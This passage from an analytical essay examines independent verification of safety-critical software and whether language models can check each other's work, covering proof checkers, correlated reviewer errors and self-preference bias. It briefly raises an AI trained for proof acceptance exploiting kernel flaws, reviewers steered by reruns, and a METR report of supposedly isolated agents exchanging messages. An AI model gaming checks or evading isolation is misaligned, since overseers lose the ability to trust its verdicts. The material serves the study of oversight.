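Nobody can measure P_B by testing. One failure shows that a channel is imperfect, but a run of successes doesn't show whether it is perfect or just very good. For example, a channel that fails once in a million demands has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 random tests. There is also no large collection of similar channels in which to count the perfect ones, so P_B has to express an assessor's degree of belief.

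Formal proof is better evidence because it can cover every input. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P_B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. They also admit that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities, so they had little idea what values assessors would choose in practice.

They describe an alternative that does not require a value for C. If assessors are 95% confident that A fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, they can be at least 85% confident that the pair fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands. But a 15% doubt is a lot for a nuclear reactor, and the result gives no limit on how bad the system might be if the doubt is justified.

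In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose chance of failure is tiny but need not be zero. It is easier to believe that a real device is quasi-perfect than that it is perfect, but the belief still needs to be justified.

### A perfect monitor can watch the wrong thing

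On 8 February 2005, two of the four engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two fuel computers, and the one that appeared healthier controlled the pumps. It gave the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps.

A separate unit monitored the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning. But the aircraft's warning computer ignored this warning unless both fuel computers had failed, and by its definition of failure, they had not. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. The monitor was separate from the fuel computers, but whether the crew received its warning depended on the same mistaken definition of a working computer.

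Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier. This check is based on what the aircraft needs to fly safely rather than on the fuel computers' list of tasks. They recommend taking a monitor's requirements from the safety case, the argument that the whole system is safe, because the software may meet its own requirements while the aircraft is in danger.

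False alarms can be dangerous too. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor reset one of the aircraft's data connections, and the main instrument displays went blank for a while. The monitor met its requirement, so a higher probability of perfection would not have helped.

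### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians use proof checkers to avoid having to trust a proof's author. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, the author supplies a formal statement and a proof of it. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from definitions, accepted assumptions or earlier steps. The kernel applies the same rules whether the author is a professor, a student or a language model.

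Suppose an altimeter reports whole feet, and a program turns the warning on when the altitude h is 10,001 or more. The author wants to prove that the warning is on exactly when h > 10,000:

1. For whole numbers, a < b means the same as a + 1 ≤ b.
2. Put 10,000 in place of a, and h in place of b.
3. So 10,000 < h means the same as 10,001 ≤ h, which is the program's rule.

The checker confirms that the first line is an accepted definition and that the author made the substitution correctly. Unlike a test, the proof covers every altitude. If the program used 10,000 instead of 10,001, the last step would fail. A rejected proof doesn't always mean the program is faulty, because the error may be in the author's argument.

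Now suppose the person who writes the formal statement misreads "above":

| Formal statement: the warning is on exactly when | Program turns the warning on at | Can a proof pass? | Does the program meet "above 10,000 feet"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h > 10,000 | 10,001 or more | yes | yes |
| h > 10,000 | 10,000 or more | no | no |
| h ≥ 10,000 | 10,000 or more | yes | no |

In the last row, the proof is correct but proves the wrong statement. The kernel has no access to the English sentence, so a person has to compare the formal statement with it. That person should also check which assumptions the proof uses, because a false assumption can be used to prove anything.

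Littlewood and Rushby's bound gives a rough idea of how far to trust the kernel. If a model's proofs are wrong one time in ten, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the kernel has a flaw, at most about one proof in 100,000 should be both wrong and accepted. But this assumes that the model isn't looking for flaws in the kernel. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted might find and exploit one, so its proofs would be wrong more often when the kernel was unsound. Checking the proof with a second kernel written by another team would make such a flaw harder to exploit.

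### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had formalised many of the proofs in Lean and would add more. By late November, about 42% of the main results had been formalised, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

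| | Main results with a Lean proof | Main results without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share | about 42% | about 58% |
| What the kernel has checked | every step of the Lean proof | nothing |
| What a reader needs to check before believing the result | the formal statement and the assumptions | the whole argument |

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen more. A proof checker is good at catching sign errors because an argument that depends on the wrong sign fails at that step.

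#### Results without a Lean proof

OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

Readers have to check those results the traditional way, which is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Some papers are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

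#### Results with a Lean proof

A reader can be confident in a formalised theorem without following the argument, but the accompanying paper may still be wrong. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with both a written proof and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the two and found that they took different steps. At one point, the written proof takes out the fourth power of a function where the Lean proof takes out its square. The Lean code also proves a bound that the main theorem doesn't seem to use.

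Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but the Lean proof is not evidence that each step in the paper is correct. An aircraft manufacturer could have the same problem if it proved a program correct but gave engineers an unchecked explanation of how it works.

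Authors can make these differences visible. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026), which builds on one of OpenAI's formal results, lists the Lean code behind each formalised statement and notes where the wording differs. For example, one condition requires at least seven connections at each point of a network in the formal version, but only five in the printed version. The paper explains that this makes no difference because every network it uses has more.

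People who work with Lean expect formal statements to contain mistakes. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, a library of formally stated problems, invites corrections to statements that don't express what their authors intended. TauCetiProject, another Lean project, instructs its AI reviewers to look for such statements and for vacuous ones. For example, "if the aircraft is above 10,000 feet and below 5,000 feet, the warning is on" is vacuous because no altitude meets both conditions, so every program satisfies it.

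### Which safety checks can work this way

Industry can use language models and conventional checkers together. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) gave language models the English requirements and the code for nine control systems from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. The models turned each requirement into an assertion, a condition that the program must satisfy. ESBMC, a conventional checker, then searched for a way to violate each assertion within a limited number of steps.

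With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the method reached 46.5% verification accuracy, similar to that of a NASA tool that needs more manual work. That model dates from 2024, so the score is little guide to how newer ones would perform. But the study also found that models sometimes misinterpreted the specification, which better proof-searching by ESBMC wouldn't correct. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) warns that in computer chip design, too, assertions, tests and proofs can satisfy the available tools without capturing everything the designers intended.

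So a simple checker is most useful where somebody has already expressed the question formally:

| Question | Can a proof settle it? | What a person still has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the program ever divide by zero? | yes | whether the assumptions about its inputs are realistic |
| Does the code meet a formal requirement? | yes | whether the requirement matches the English |
| Does a bank's program calculate the formula in its documentation? | yes | whether the formula suits the loans |
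| Do two requirements contradict each other? | yes, once both are formal | which one to change |
| Is 10,000 feet the right threshold? | no | what pilots need |
| Does the hazard analysis include every hazard? | no | what else could go wrong |

Aviation standards already provide a way to use the first two. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal methods to meet some verification objectives. They may still need to qualify the proof checker under DO-330, but the checker's operational requirement, to accept only valid proofs, is much easier to state and test than a requirement to "report every way in which the code fails to comply".

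The last two questions are different because there is nothing complete to compare the answer with. An engineer could derive the threshold from a formal model of how pilots respond to thin air, and a checker could verify the derivation, but somebody would still have to decide whether the model describes real pilots. A tool can make that judgement easier, for example by showing a pilot that the warning stays off at 9,000 feet and asking whether that is acceptable.

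## How well language models find each other's errors

A proof checker can't determine whether a formal statement matches an English requirement. That takes reading and judgment, as does much other verification. A project that automates this work will probably use a language model. If another language model wrote the material being checked, the check is useful only to the extent that the reviewing model finds errors the writing model missed.

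### What a fresh start removes

Suppose a model writes the altitude program and misreads "above 10,000 feet" as including 10,000. If a user then asks in the same conversation whether the code is correct, the model's input already contains its own argument that the code is correct. Context separation removes this influence by giving the checker the requirement and the code, but not the author's conversation, reasoning or tests. The checker may still be another copy of the same model. Model separation means the checker is a different model, usually from another developer.

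A fresh copy still has the training that made the first copy misread "above", and a different model may share much of that training. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of public text and use similar methods to turn a text predictor into an assistant. They sometimes also train one model on another's output, which can pass on the other model's mistakes.

There is good evidence that models correct errors less often in their own output than in text from elsewhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models, on average, left uncorrected 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors were not theirs. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the stronger models in the comparison, left 41.4% uncorrected. A fresh context should help with such errors, because the work is no longer presented to the checker as its own.

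Having a second copy of the same model check the work doesn't help with errors that come from training. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites an experiment in which one copy of a model handed its work to another. In 90% of the tasks where either copy failed, both did. Switching to a different model weakened the correlation between failures, but switching only the vendor did not.

### When both models are wrong

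Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They did this for every pair of models on each of two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had 71 models and about 14,000 questions. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, had 349 models and about 12,000 questions.

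| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Sharing a developer raised models' agreement on their errors by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers and had different designs.

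These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong. If a checker answers the question itself and compares the results, the share of errors it catches also depends on how often both are wrong. Suppose the checker gets half of the questions wrong that the author gets wrong. If the two agree 60% of the time when both are wrong, the checker accepts 30% of the author's errors. If it picked wrong answers at random, it would accept about 17%. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers to grade the others. Less accurate models looked better than they were, especially those from the grader's own developer.

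Most of those models are now out of date, but newer ones show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. The judges matched the answer key 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and two judges were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. If each judge is wrong in 8% of cases, two independent judges would both be wrong in about 0.6% of cases, while two of these judges would both be wrong in about 5%. That means when one judge in a pair was wrong, the other was wrong too about 60% of the time.

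Hossain and colleagues account for correlated errors by calculating an effective number of judges. For n judges with average error correlation ρ, this number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much information on the average error rate as 1.4 independent ones. Using models from several providers didn't help much, because across six leading models, errors were about as correlated between providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models from Google (0.40).

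Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models (0.07), but the small models made many more errors overall. When the researchers added five small models to the six leading ones, the majority vote was right in 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Mistakes in the answer key may account for part of this correlation, because all the judges that answer a question correctly are marked wrong together if the key is wrong. If 5% of the key were wrong, judges that each erred independently about 3% of the time would produce roughly the figures for GPT, Claude and Grok. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of random mistakes in the key, but on a weaker group of ten judges, whose many real errors would hide that effect. Mistakes in the key could also help explain why Kim and colleagues found more agreement among accurate models.

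Correlation between pairs also doesn't determine how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. No vote among these models could have solved those 17. Here too, the answer key may be wrong on a problem that all 67 models fail, or the grading program may not recognise a correct answer. Chen had already regraded the answers once because an earlier program misread long ones.

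### The same model in a fresh context

Answering a question is a different task from finding faults in someone else's work. Sion and April tested fault-finding directly on three small web services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. Each had a specification of ten requirements. Sion and April wrote the first service themselves, and two models that took no other part in the comparison wrote the other two.

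Claude Sonnet 5.5 read each specification, wrote the program and its own tests, and repaired the program until the tests passed. A checker in a fresh context then wrote tests from the specification alone, and added more after seeing the program. It also received up to six slightly altered versions of the program that its tests had missed, and could write tests to catch them. The researchers repeated the process five times for each service with each of two checkers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

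Sion and April scored the tests by running them on 46 versions of the services, each with one seeded fault. A test counted only if it passed on a correct reference version.

| Service | Seeded faults | Author's own tests | Same model, fresh context | Another provider's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents and payments | 14 | 77.1% | 92.9% | 72.9% |
| Room booking | 17 | 84.7% | 100% | 91.8% |
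| Equipment loans | 15 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 90.7% |
| Average of the services | 46 in all | 85.1% | 95.4% | 85.1% |

The same model in a fresh context did better than the author's tests on 11 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34. It did better than the other provider's model on 13 faults and never worse. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, and Sion and April had registered both comparisons before the main runs.

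One seeded fault concerned retried payments. If a customer's connection drops and she pays again, the service should recognise the retry and charge her once. The specification ties this protection to the customer, but the faulty version ties it to her login session, so if she logs in again before retrying, she pays twice. The author's program always handled this correctly, but its tests never covered it, so they would still have passed if a later change had broken it.

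The experiment shows that a fresh checker fills gaps in the author's tests. Because the author's programs were correct in all 15 runs, it does not show whether the checker would catch a requirement that the author had misread, which is the danger in the altitude example.

#### A fault in the scoring

After the runs, Sion and April found a defect in their test program. Programmers often write one test to run with several sets of values. The test program didn't supply those values, so these tests crashed even on the correct version. The defect accounted for 282 of the 323 checker tests that the researchers had discarded as invalid.

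Rescoring the same tests with the defect repaired hardly changed the main result. Across five runs of 46 faults, or 230 chances, the same-model checker went from 220 detections to 221, the other provider's model from 197 to 200, and the author's tests stayed at 196. The defect mattered more for deciding whether to release a program. Before the repair, the same-model checker's tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of the 15 runs. Afterwards, they would still have done so in eight.

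#### What the comparison mixes together

Sion and April point out that GPT-5.5 differs from Claude Sonnet 5.5 in capability as well as provider, so its lower score does not show that changing provider is harmful. GPT-5.5 also did less work, using about 70,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each run of a service, compared with about 126,000 for the same-model checker.

The other comparison also involved unequal effort. The author's tests came from the original programming session, while the checker had a further session for testing and could study the altered programs. Some of the ten-percentage-point gain may come from that extra work. A fairer test of context separation would let the author continue its original conversation with the same extra budget and the same altered programs.

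### A second model alongside the first

In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), the reviewers had to list errors instead of writing tests. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 items in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models as reviewers.

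The table shows the main comparison. In each case, the reviewer saw only the item, not the conversation or the original request.

| Reviews | Planted errors found, out of 150 |
| --- | --- |
| One by the same model | 56 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 (42.7%) |
| Two by the same model | 64 (42.7%) |
| One by each | 85 (56.7%) |

A mixed pair of reviews, one by the author's model and one by GPT-5.4, clearly found more errors than two reviews by the author's model. But a single GPT-5.4 review found as many as those two, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. Of the 145 errors for which Song had complete results, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that chance could easily explain. Song says the experiment does not separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a more capable one.

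The two reviewers missed the same errors more often than they would have if their misses were independent. The same model missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. With independent misses, about 54 errors would have been missed by both reviewers, but 65 were.

#### How far to trust the records

Song is the only author, and the experiment reuses items and same-model reviews from his earlier papers, which were not peer-reviewed. He audited all 900 records and excluded one run of 30 same-conversation reviews and 14 failed calls. In the excluded run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the files, so he could not confirm that a model had written them. He calls the remaining same-model records unverified because there is no raw output to compare them with.

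The scoring may also favour GPT-5.4. A program matched each reported error to the planted ones partly by comparing keywords, and the planted errors were described in Korean. In the run behind the table, 20 of the 30 same-model reviews were in English, while most of the others were in Korean. The program could therefore have missed some correct findings in the same-model reviews.

That run was also favourable to the mixed pair. In other combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and same-model pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Mixed pairs still found more, but any bias in the scoring would affect all of these figures.

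### Why the two experiments differ

Sion and April replaced the same-model checker with another model, whereas Song's main result comes from using another model alongside it. Song found no significant difference between a single review by GPT-5.4 and a single review by the same model. A second checker would also have had little left to find in Sion and April's study. In the original scoring, one seeded fault in the loans service went undetected in every run of every condition, and GPT-5.5 detected no fault more often than Claude did.

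The type of work may matter too. On Song's code items, the same model scored higher than GPT-5.4, which agrees with Sion and April's result. GPT-5.4 did much better on the tutorials. Song did not test these differences for significance.

The two experiments are harder to reconcile on whether a fresh context helps. Song gave each reviewer a score that combined the share of planted errors it found with the share of its reports that were right. Reviewers scored 28.6% in a fresh context and 27.1% in the author's conversation, a difference that chance could explain. The reviewer in the author's conversation could also see the request, which may have helped it. Asking for a second review in that conversation lowered the score to 21.7%, significantly below the fresh-context score. A fresh context may help mainly by avoiding bad second reviews, or it may help with writing tests but not with reading,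 and neither experiment can settle which.

#### A design that separates capability from difference

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then review their own solutions and each other's. The reviewer could not run the code and returned either the original program or a corrected one.

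| Author of the draft | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 104 | 98 |

Claude reviewed both models' drafts better than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts but made Claude's worse, because it broke 13 of Claude's correct programs and repaired only three faulty ones.

This design can test whether a reviewer helps more simply because it is a different model from the author. The two same-model pairings and the two mixed pairings each include every model once as author and once as reviewer, so differences in capability should roughly cancel out. If using a different model helped in its own right, the mixed pairings should have produced noticeably more correct programs. They produced 200 in total, compared with 204 for the same-model pairings, though a difference of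 four programs means little.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, did find a benefit. It tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems and measured how much more often accepted answers were right than answers overall. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. Checkers from another model family gave the largest gains on average, and models checking their own answers gave the smallest. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

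Lu and colleagues suggest that some models have little to gain from a second check because they already check their work while answering. Models in the Qwen3 family did so in 96% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for some older families. The models in this study had at most 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the results may not apply to the largest current models.

Together, these results favour choosing the most capable checker first, even if it comes from the same developer as the author. A different model is then most useful as a second checker, in work where the first still misses many errors.

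#### What the checker reads

Giving a reviewer different information can matter more than using a different model. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), four models from three families reviewed five functions, each with one planted bug, without seeing a specification. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much specialised knowledge the bug required. In an earlier test, a single model reviewed a function that calculated an interest rate between two known points. In all five reviews, it criticised something else and accepted the wrong method. A reviewer who hadn't seen the word "above" in the altitude program's specification would have the same difficulty, because code that turns the warning on at 10,000 feet looks reasonable.

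*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Different models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% for checks that drew on independent sources. This is a second-hand report, but it is consistent with the lesson of the Hubble mirror.

### Whether models favour their own work

A model may grade its own answer highly because it favours its own work, because the answer is good, or because it made the same mistake when writing the answer and when judging it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter comparison, which measures self-preference as how much more often a judge prefers its own wrong answer than it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model.

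The results depend on the task. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that model judges favoured their own output even when they marked it against specific criteria. On programming tasks, the bias was stronger when the judge correctly recognised its own work. The bias persisted among the outputs that were most predictable to each judge, so a preference for familiar text does not fully explain it.

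Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections made by themselves or by other models in a task with no correct answer. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared and even reversed slightly. When labels were added, judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them.

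A project can easily remove such labels, and should do so even when the checker is a different model, since a label attributing the work to another author may make the checker too harsh. Removing labels won't prevent a model from recognising its own style or repeating its own mistake.

### How much current reviewers miss

These comparisons between pairings don't measure how often the reviewers are right. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, whether finished code was correct, without naming its author. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

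The models corrected more of their mistakes when warned from outside. In another part of the experiment, they received only a message that verification had failed, and then repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes. They had been able to fix these mistakes but had not noticed them.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes to Django, a web framework, each at three levels of effort. The reviewers started in a fresh context and could run code. Every change had already passed one set of tests, but stricter tests and a manual recheck showed that 55 were wrong.

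| | Reviews | Reviewer rejected the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong changes | 495 | 205 (41%) |
| Correct changes | 315 | 27 (9%) |

Raising the effort setting helped. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no model accepted less than 45% of them at any setting. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a tool for this kind of review, so they had an incentive to report a better result.

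The real performance could be better than this. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not require what the stricter tests check, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted those changes. The faults were also harder to find than average, since an earlier set of tests had missed them. But a second checker usually has to find faults that the first check missed.

These rates are very different from the 95% in Sion and April's experiment. Their checker wrote tests for small services with precise specifications, and the test program decided whether each one passed. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers had to reach a verdict themselves on code from real projects. Someone can run a model's test on other versions of the code to see which faults it catches, but can't do that with a verdict of "correct".

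A high detection rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that called every program vulnerable would catch every real vulnerability. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable to attack, and recognised the weakness in 70. This shows that models can find errors in their own work when asked to, but because all 89 programs were vulnerable, it doesn't show how often the models would wrongly flag a safe one.

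### Reviews of safety arguments

There is much less evidence on reviewing the argument that a whole system is safe. These arguments, called assurance cases, break a claim such as "the aircraft is acceptably safe" into smaller claims and link each to evidence. An assurance case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) turned established review criteria into formal rules and used them to instruct GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best. The models identified some real problems, but they also invented others or gave advice too general to help someone revise the argument. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews.

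All four models are much older than current ones. The researchers also scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but those scores don't show how many dangerous gaps a model would miss. A coherent and informative review could discuss every claim in the document and still overlook a hazard that nobody had listed. A better test would remove known hazards or supporting evidence from complete assurance cases and count how many gaps each model found.

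### How many faults a test needs

A checker that finds every fault in a test may still miss others later. The earlier calculation for 300 boundary errors extends to any number of faults n. If the checker misses each fault with probability p, the chance that it misses none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible, the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

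The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Faults tested, with none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| 17 | 16% |
| 46 | 6.3% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To support a claim that a checker misses fewer than one fault in 1,000, a team needs to test it on about 3,000 faults and find no misses. If the checker misses one, the team needs about 4,700 faults.

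The same calculation applies to a pair of checkers if a miss means that both overlooked the fault. The team has to test the two together, even though testing them separately might take less work. If each checker caught all of 100 faults in separate tests, each would have an upper bound of about 3% on its miss rate. Multiplying the two bounds would give 0.09%, but that assumes the checkers fail independently. Even programs from different providers' models shared faults in the experiment by Ron and colleagues.

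Running a checker repeatedly on the same faults is no substitute for testing it on new ones. In Sion and April's room-booking service, the same-model checker found all 17 faults in all five runs. Treating these as 85 separate successes would give an upper bound of about 3.5% on its miss rate, but five attempts at one fault tell us little about how the checker would handle a different one. Counting each fault once gives a bound of 16%. *We Fixed the Scorer First* shows how much related observations can matter, because its result on planted defects disappeared after a correction for them.

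The faults must also be representative of those the checker will face. Sion and April's faults were small edits to a correct program, and Song's were planted by a model. Neither set is a random sample of the mistakes that developers' models make in real work. Testing a checker on 3,000 easy faults would not support a claim about how well it finds hard ones.

At the prices Shen and colleagues paid, running such a test with 3,000 reviews by Claude Opus 5.5 would cost only about $260. Most of the expense would come from collecting 3,000 varied faults and confirming that each is a real fault. When Shen and colleagues rechecked their 90 changes, they had to correct 11 of the labels, or about one in eight. A test with that many wrong labels could not confirm a miss rate of one in 1,000.

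## Whether an AI system can count as the independent checker

A low miss rate makes a checker useful, but it doesn't make the checker independent. An excellent reviewer who gives way whenever the author objects can't serve as an independent check. The standards for aircraft, spacecraft, banks and nuclear weapons rely, between them, on five conditions:

1. The checker is distinct from the author.
2. The checker does not share the author's sources of error.
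3. The checker has no stake in approval, and the author does not steer it.
4. The checker can stop the work or force a correction.
5. Someone answers for the checker's verdict.

Few standards spell out all five conditions. DO-178C requires only that the engineer who verifies code did not write it, while the bank regulators' 2011 guidance was mostly about incentives, competence and influence. Accountability gets the least attention, probably because the committees that wrote the standards assumed the checker would be a person who signed her own name. With an AI checker, meeting one condition no longer makes the others likely.

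### Being distinct from the author

On a literal reading of DO-178C, a fresh copy of the model that wrote the code is distinct from the author, because the copy did not write the code it reviews. But it is like a programmer who has forgotten writing the altitude program and still interprets "above" the same way as when they wrote it.

Sion and April found that forgetting has some value, but a different person would also bring a different education and put another name on the review.

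*Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (2026) describes a working system of this kind. One agent writes the program and another writes tests from the same specification. The agents have separate job queues and do not share a conversation. The paper still states that this "is not formal independence", because both agents may have learned from similar data or received the same incomplete specification.

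Auditors should test whether the checker is separated from the author, not assume it, because isolation can fail. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. An auditor could put a made-up word in the author's notes and search the checker's records for it. Finding the word would reveal a leak, but its absence wouldn't rule one out.

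### Sharing the author's sources of error

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, treats independence as a property of an author and a checker as a pair, since the same checker may miss one author's faults and catch another's. He lists six things the two can share: their training data, the base model they descend from, the developer's training methods, the surrounding tools and instructions, the method of checking, and the standard they judge the work against. Buying the checker from another developer changes only the training methods and perhaps the base model.

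Organisational separation is an even poorer guide to whether an AI checker is independent. Two companies with separate managers and budgets can meet IEEE's definition of independence while licensing the same model, one to write software and the other to review it.

Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap with a ratio:

ρ = checker's miss rate on the author's own faults / checker's miss rate on faults from elsewhere

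Suppose an author makes a fault in 10% of programs, and the checker misses 30% of those faults but only 15% of faults that somebody else planted. Then 3% of the programs have a fault that the checker misses, twice the 1.5% expected if the two failed independently, so ρ is 2.

But planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. That would push ρ above 1 for any checker, even one with nothing in common with the author. A team could allow for this by giving both sets of faults to a human reviewer. If her ratio is also about 2, the planted faults were probably too easy.

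Requiring a model's error overlap to be measured may seem unfair, since no standard requires this of people, who also share faults, as Knight and Leveson found. Ghanem replies that people and models learn in different ways from different material, so their errors should overlap less than those of two models. His evidence is that inputs altered to fool one classifier often fool others, but affect people much less, and only when people see them very briefly. This is indirect evidence that reveals little about how people or models read a requirement, and Ghanem accepts that the overlap must be measured for each pair. The fairest course is to measure it for human reviewers too.

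### Having a stake, and being steered

A human reviewer has a stake in the outcome if approval affects her pay, career or friendships. A model has no salary or career for a manager to threaten, so in this respect it might be a better checker than Boeing's authorised employees, many of whom perceived undue pressure.

But training can produce a similar bias without a financial interest. If a developer rewards a reviewing model during training each time a program is later released, the model will tend to approve programs. Sion and April therefore replace financial independence with "incentive independence", which requires that the checker's objective not depend on the author's success.

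Moving an employee to another department can remove her interest in getting the work approved, but running a model in another department doesn't remove a tendency to approve that it learned in training. Such a tendency is easier to test for, though. A person would remember a program she had already reviewed, but a team can give a model the same faulty program a hundred times, mention an urgent deadline in half of the trials, and see whether it approves the program more often in those.

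The model's developer also has commercial interests. A company that sells one model to write code and another to review it may not want the second to reject the first's code too often.

Steering is a more immediate problem, because whoever runs a model chooses its instructions, decides what it reads and can run it again. If the model catches a particular fault in 60% of runs, a team that runs it five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one report that omits the fault. A human reviewer would notice being asked the same question five times. Under Sion and April's rule of managerial independence, the author's system may not start, configure or stop the checker.

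### Being able to stop the work

Software can block a release more reliably than a person can. A team can set its release system to refuse any program that the checker rejects, and an impatient manager can't pressure it into making an exception. But anyone who can change that setting can override the checker, so if the program's developers can change it, the checker can block a release only with their consent.

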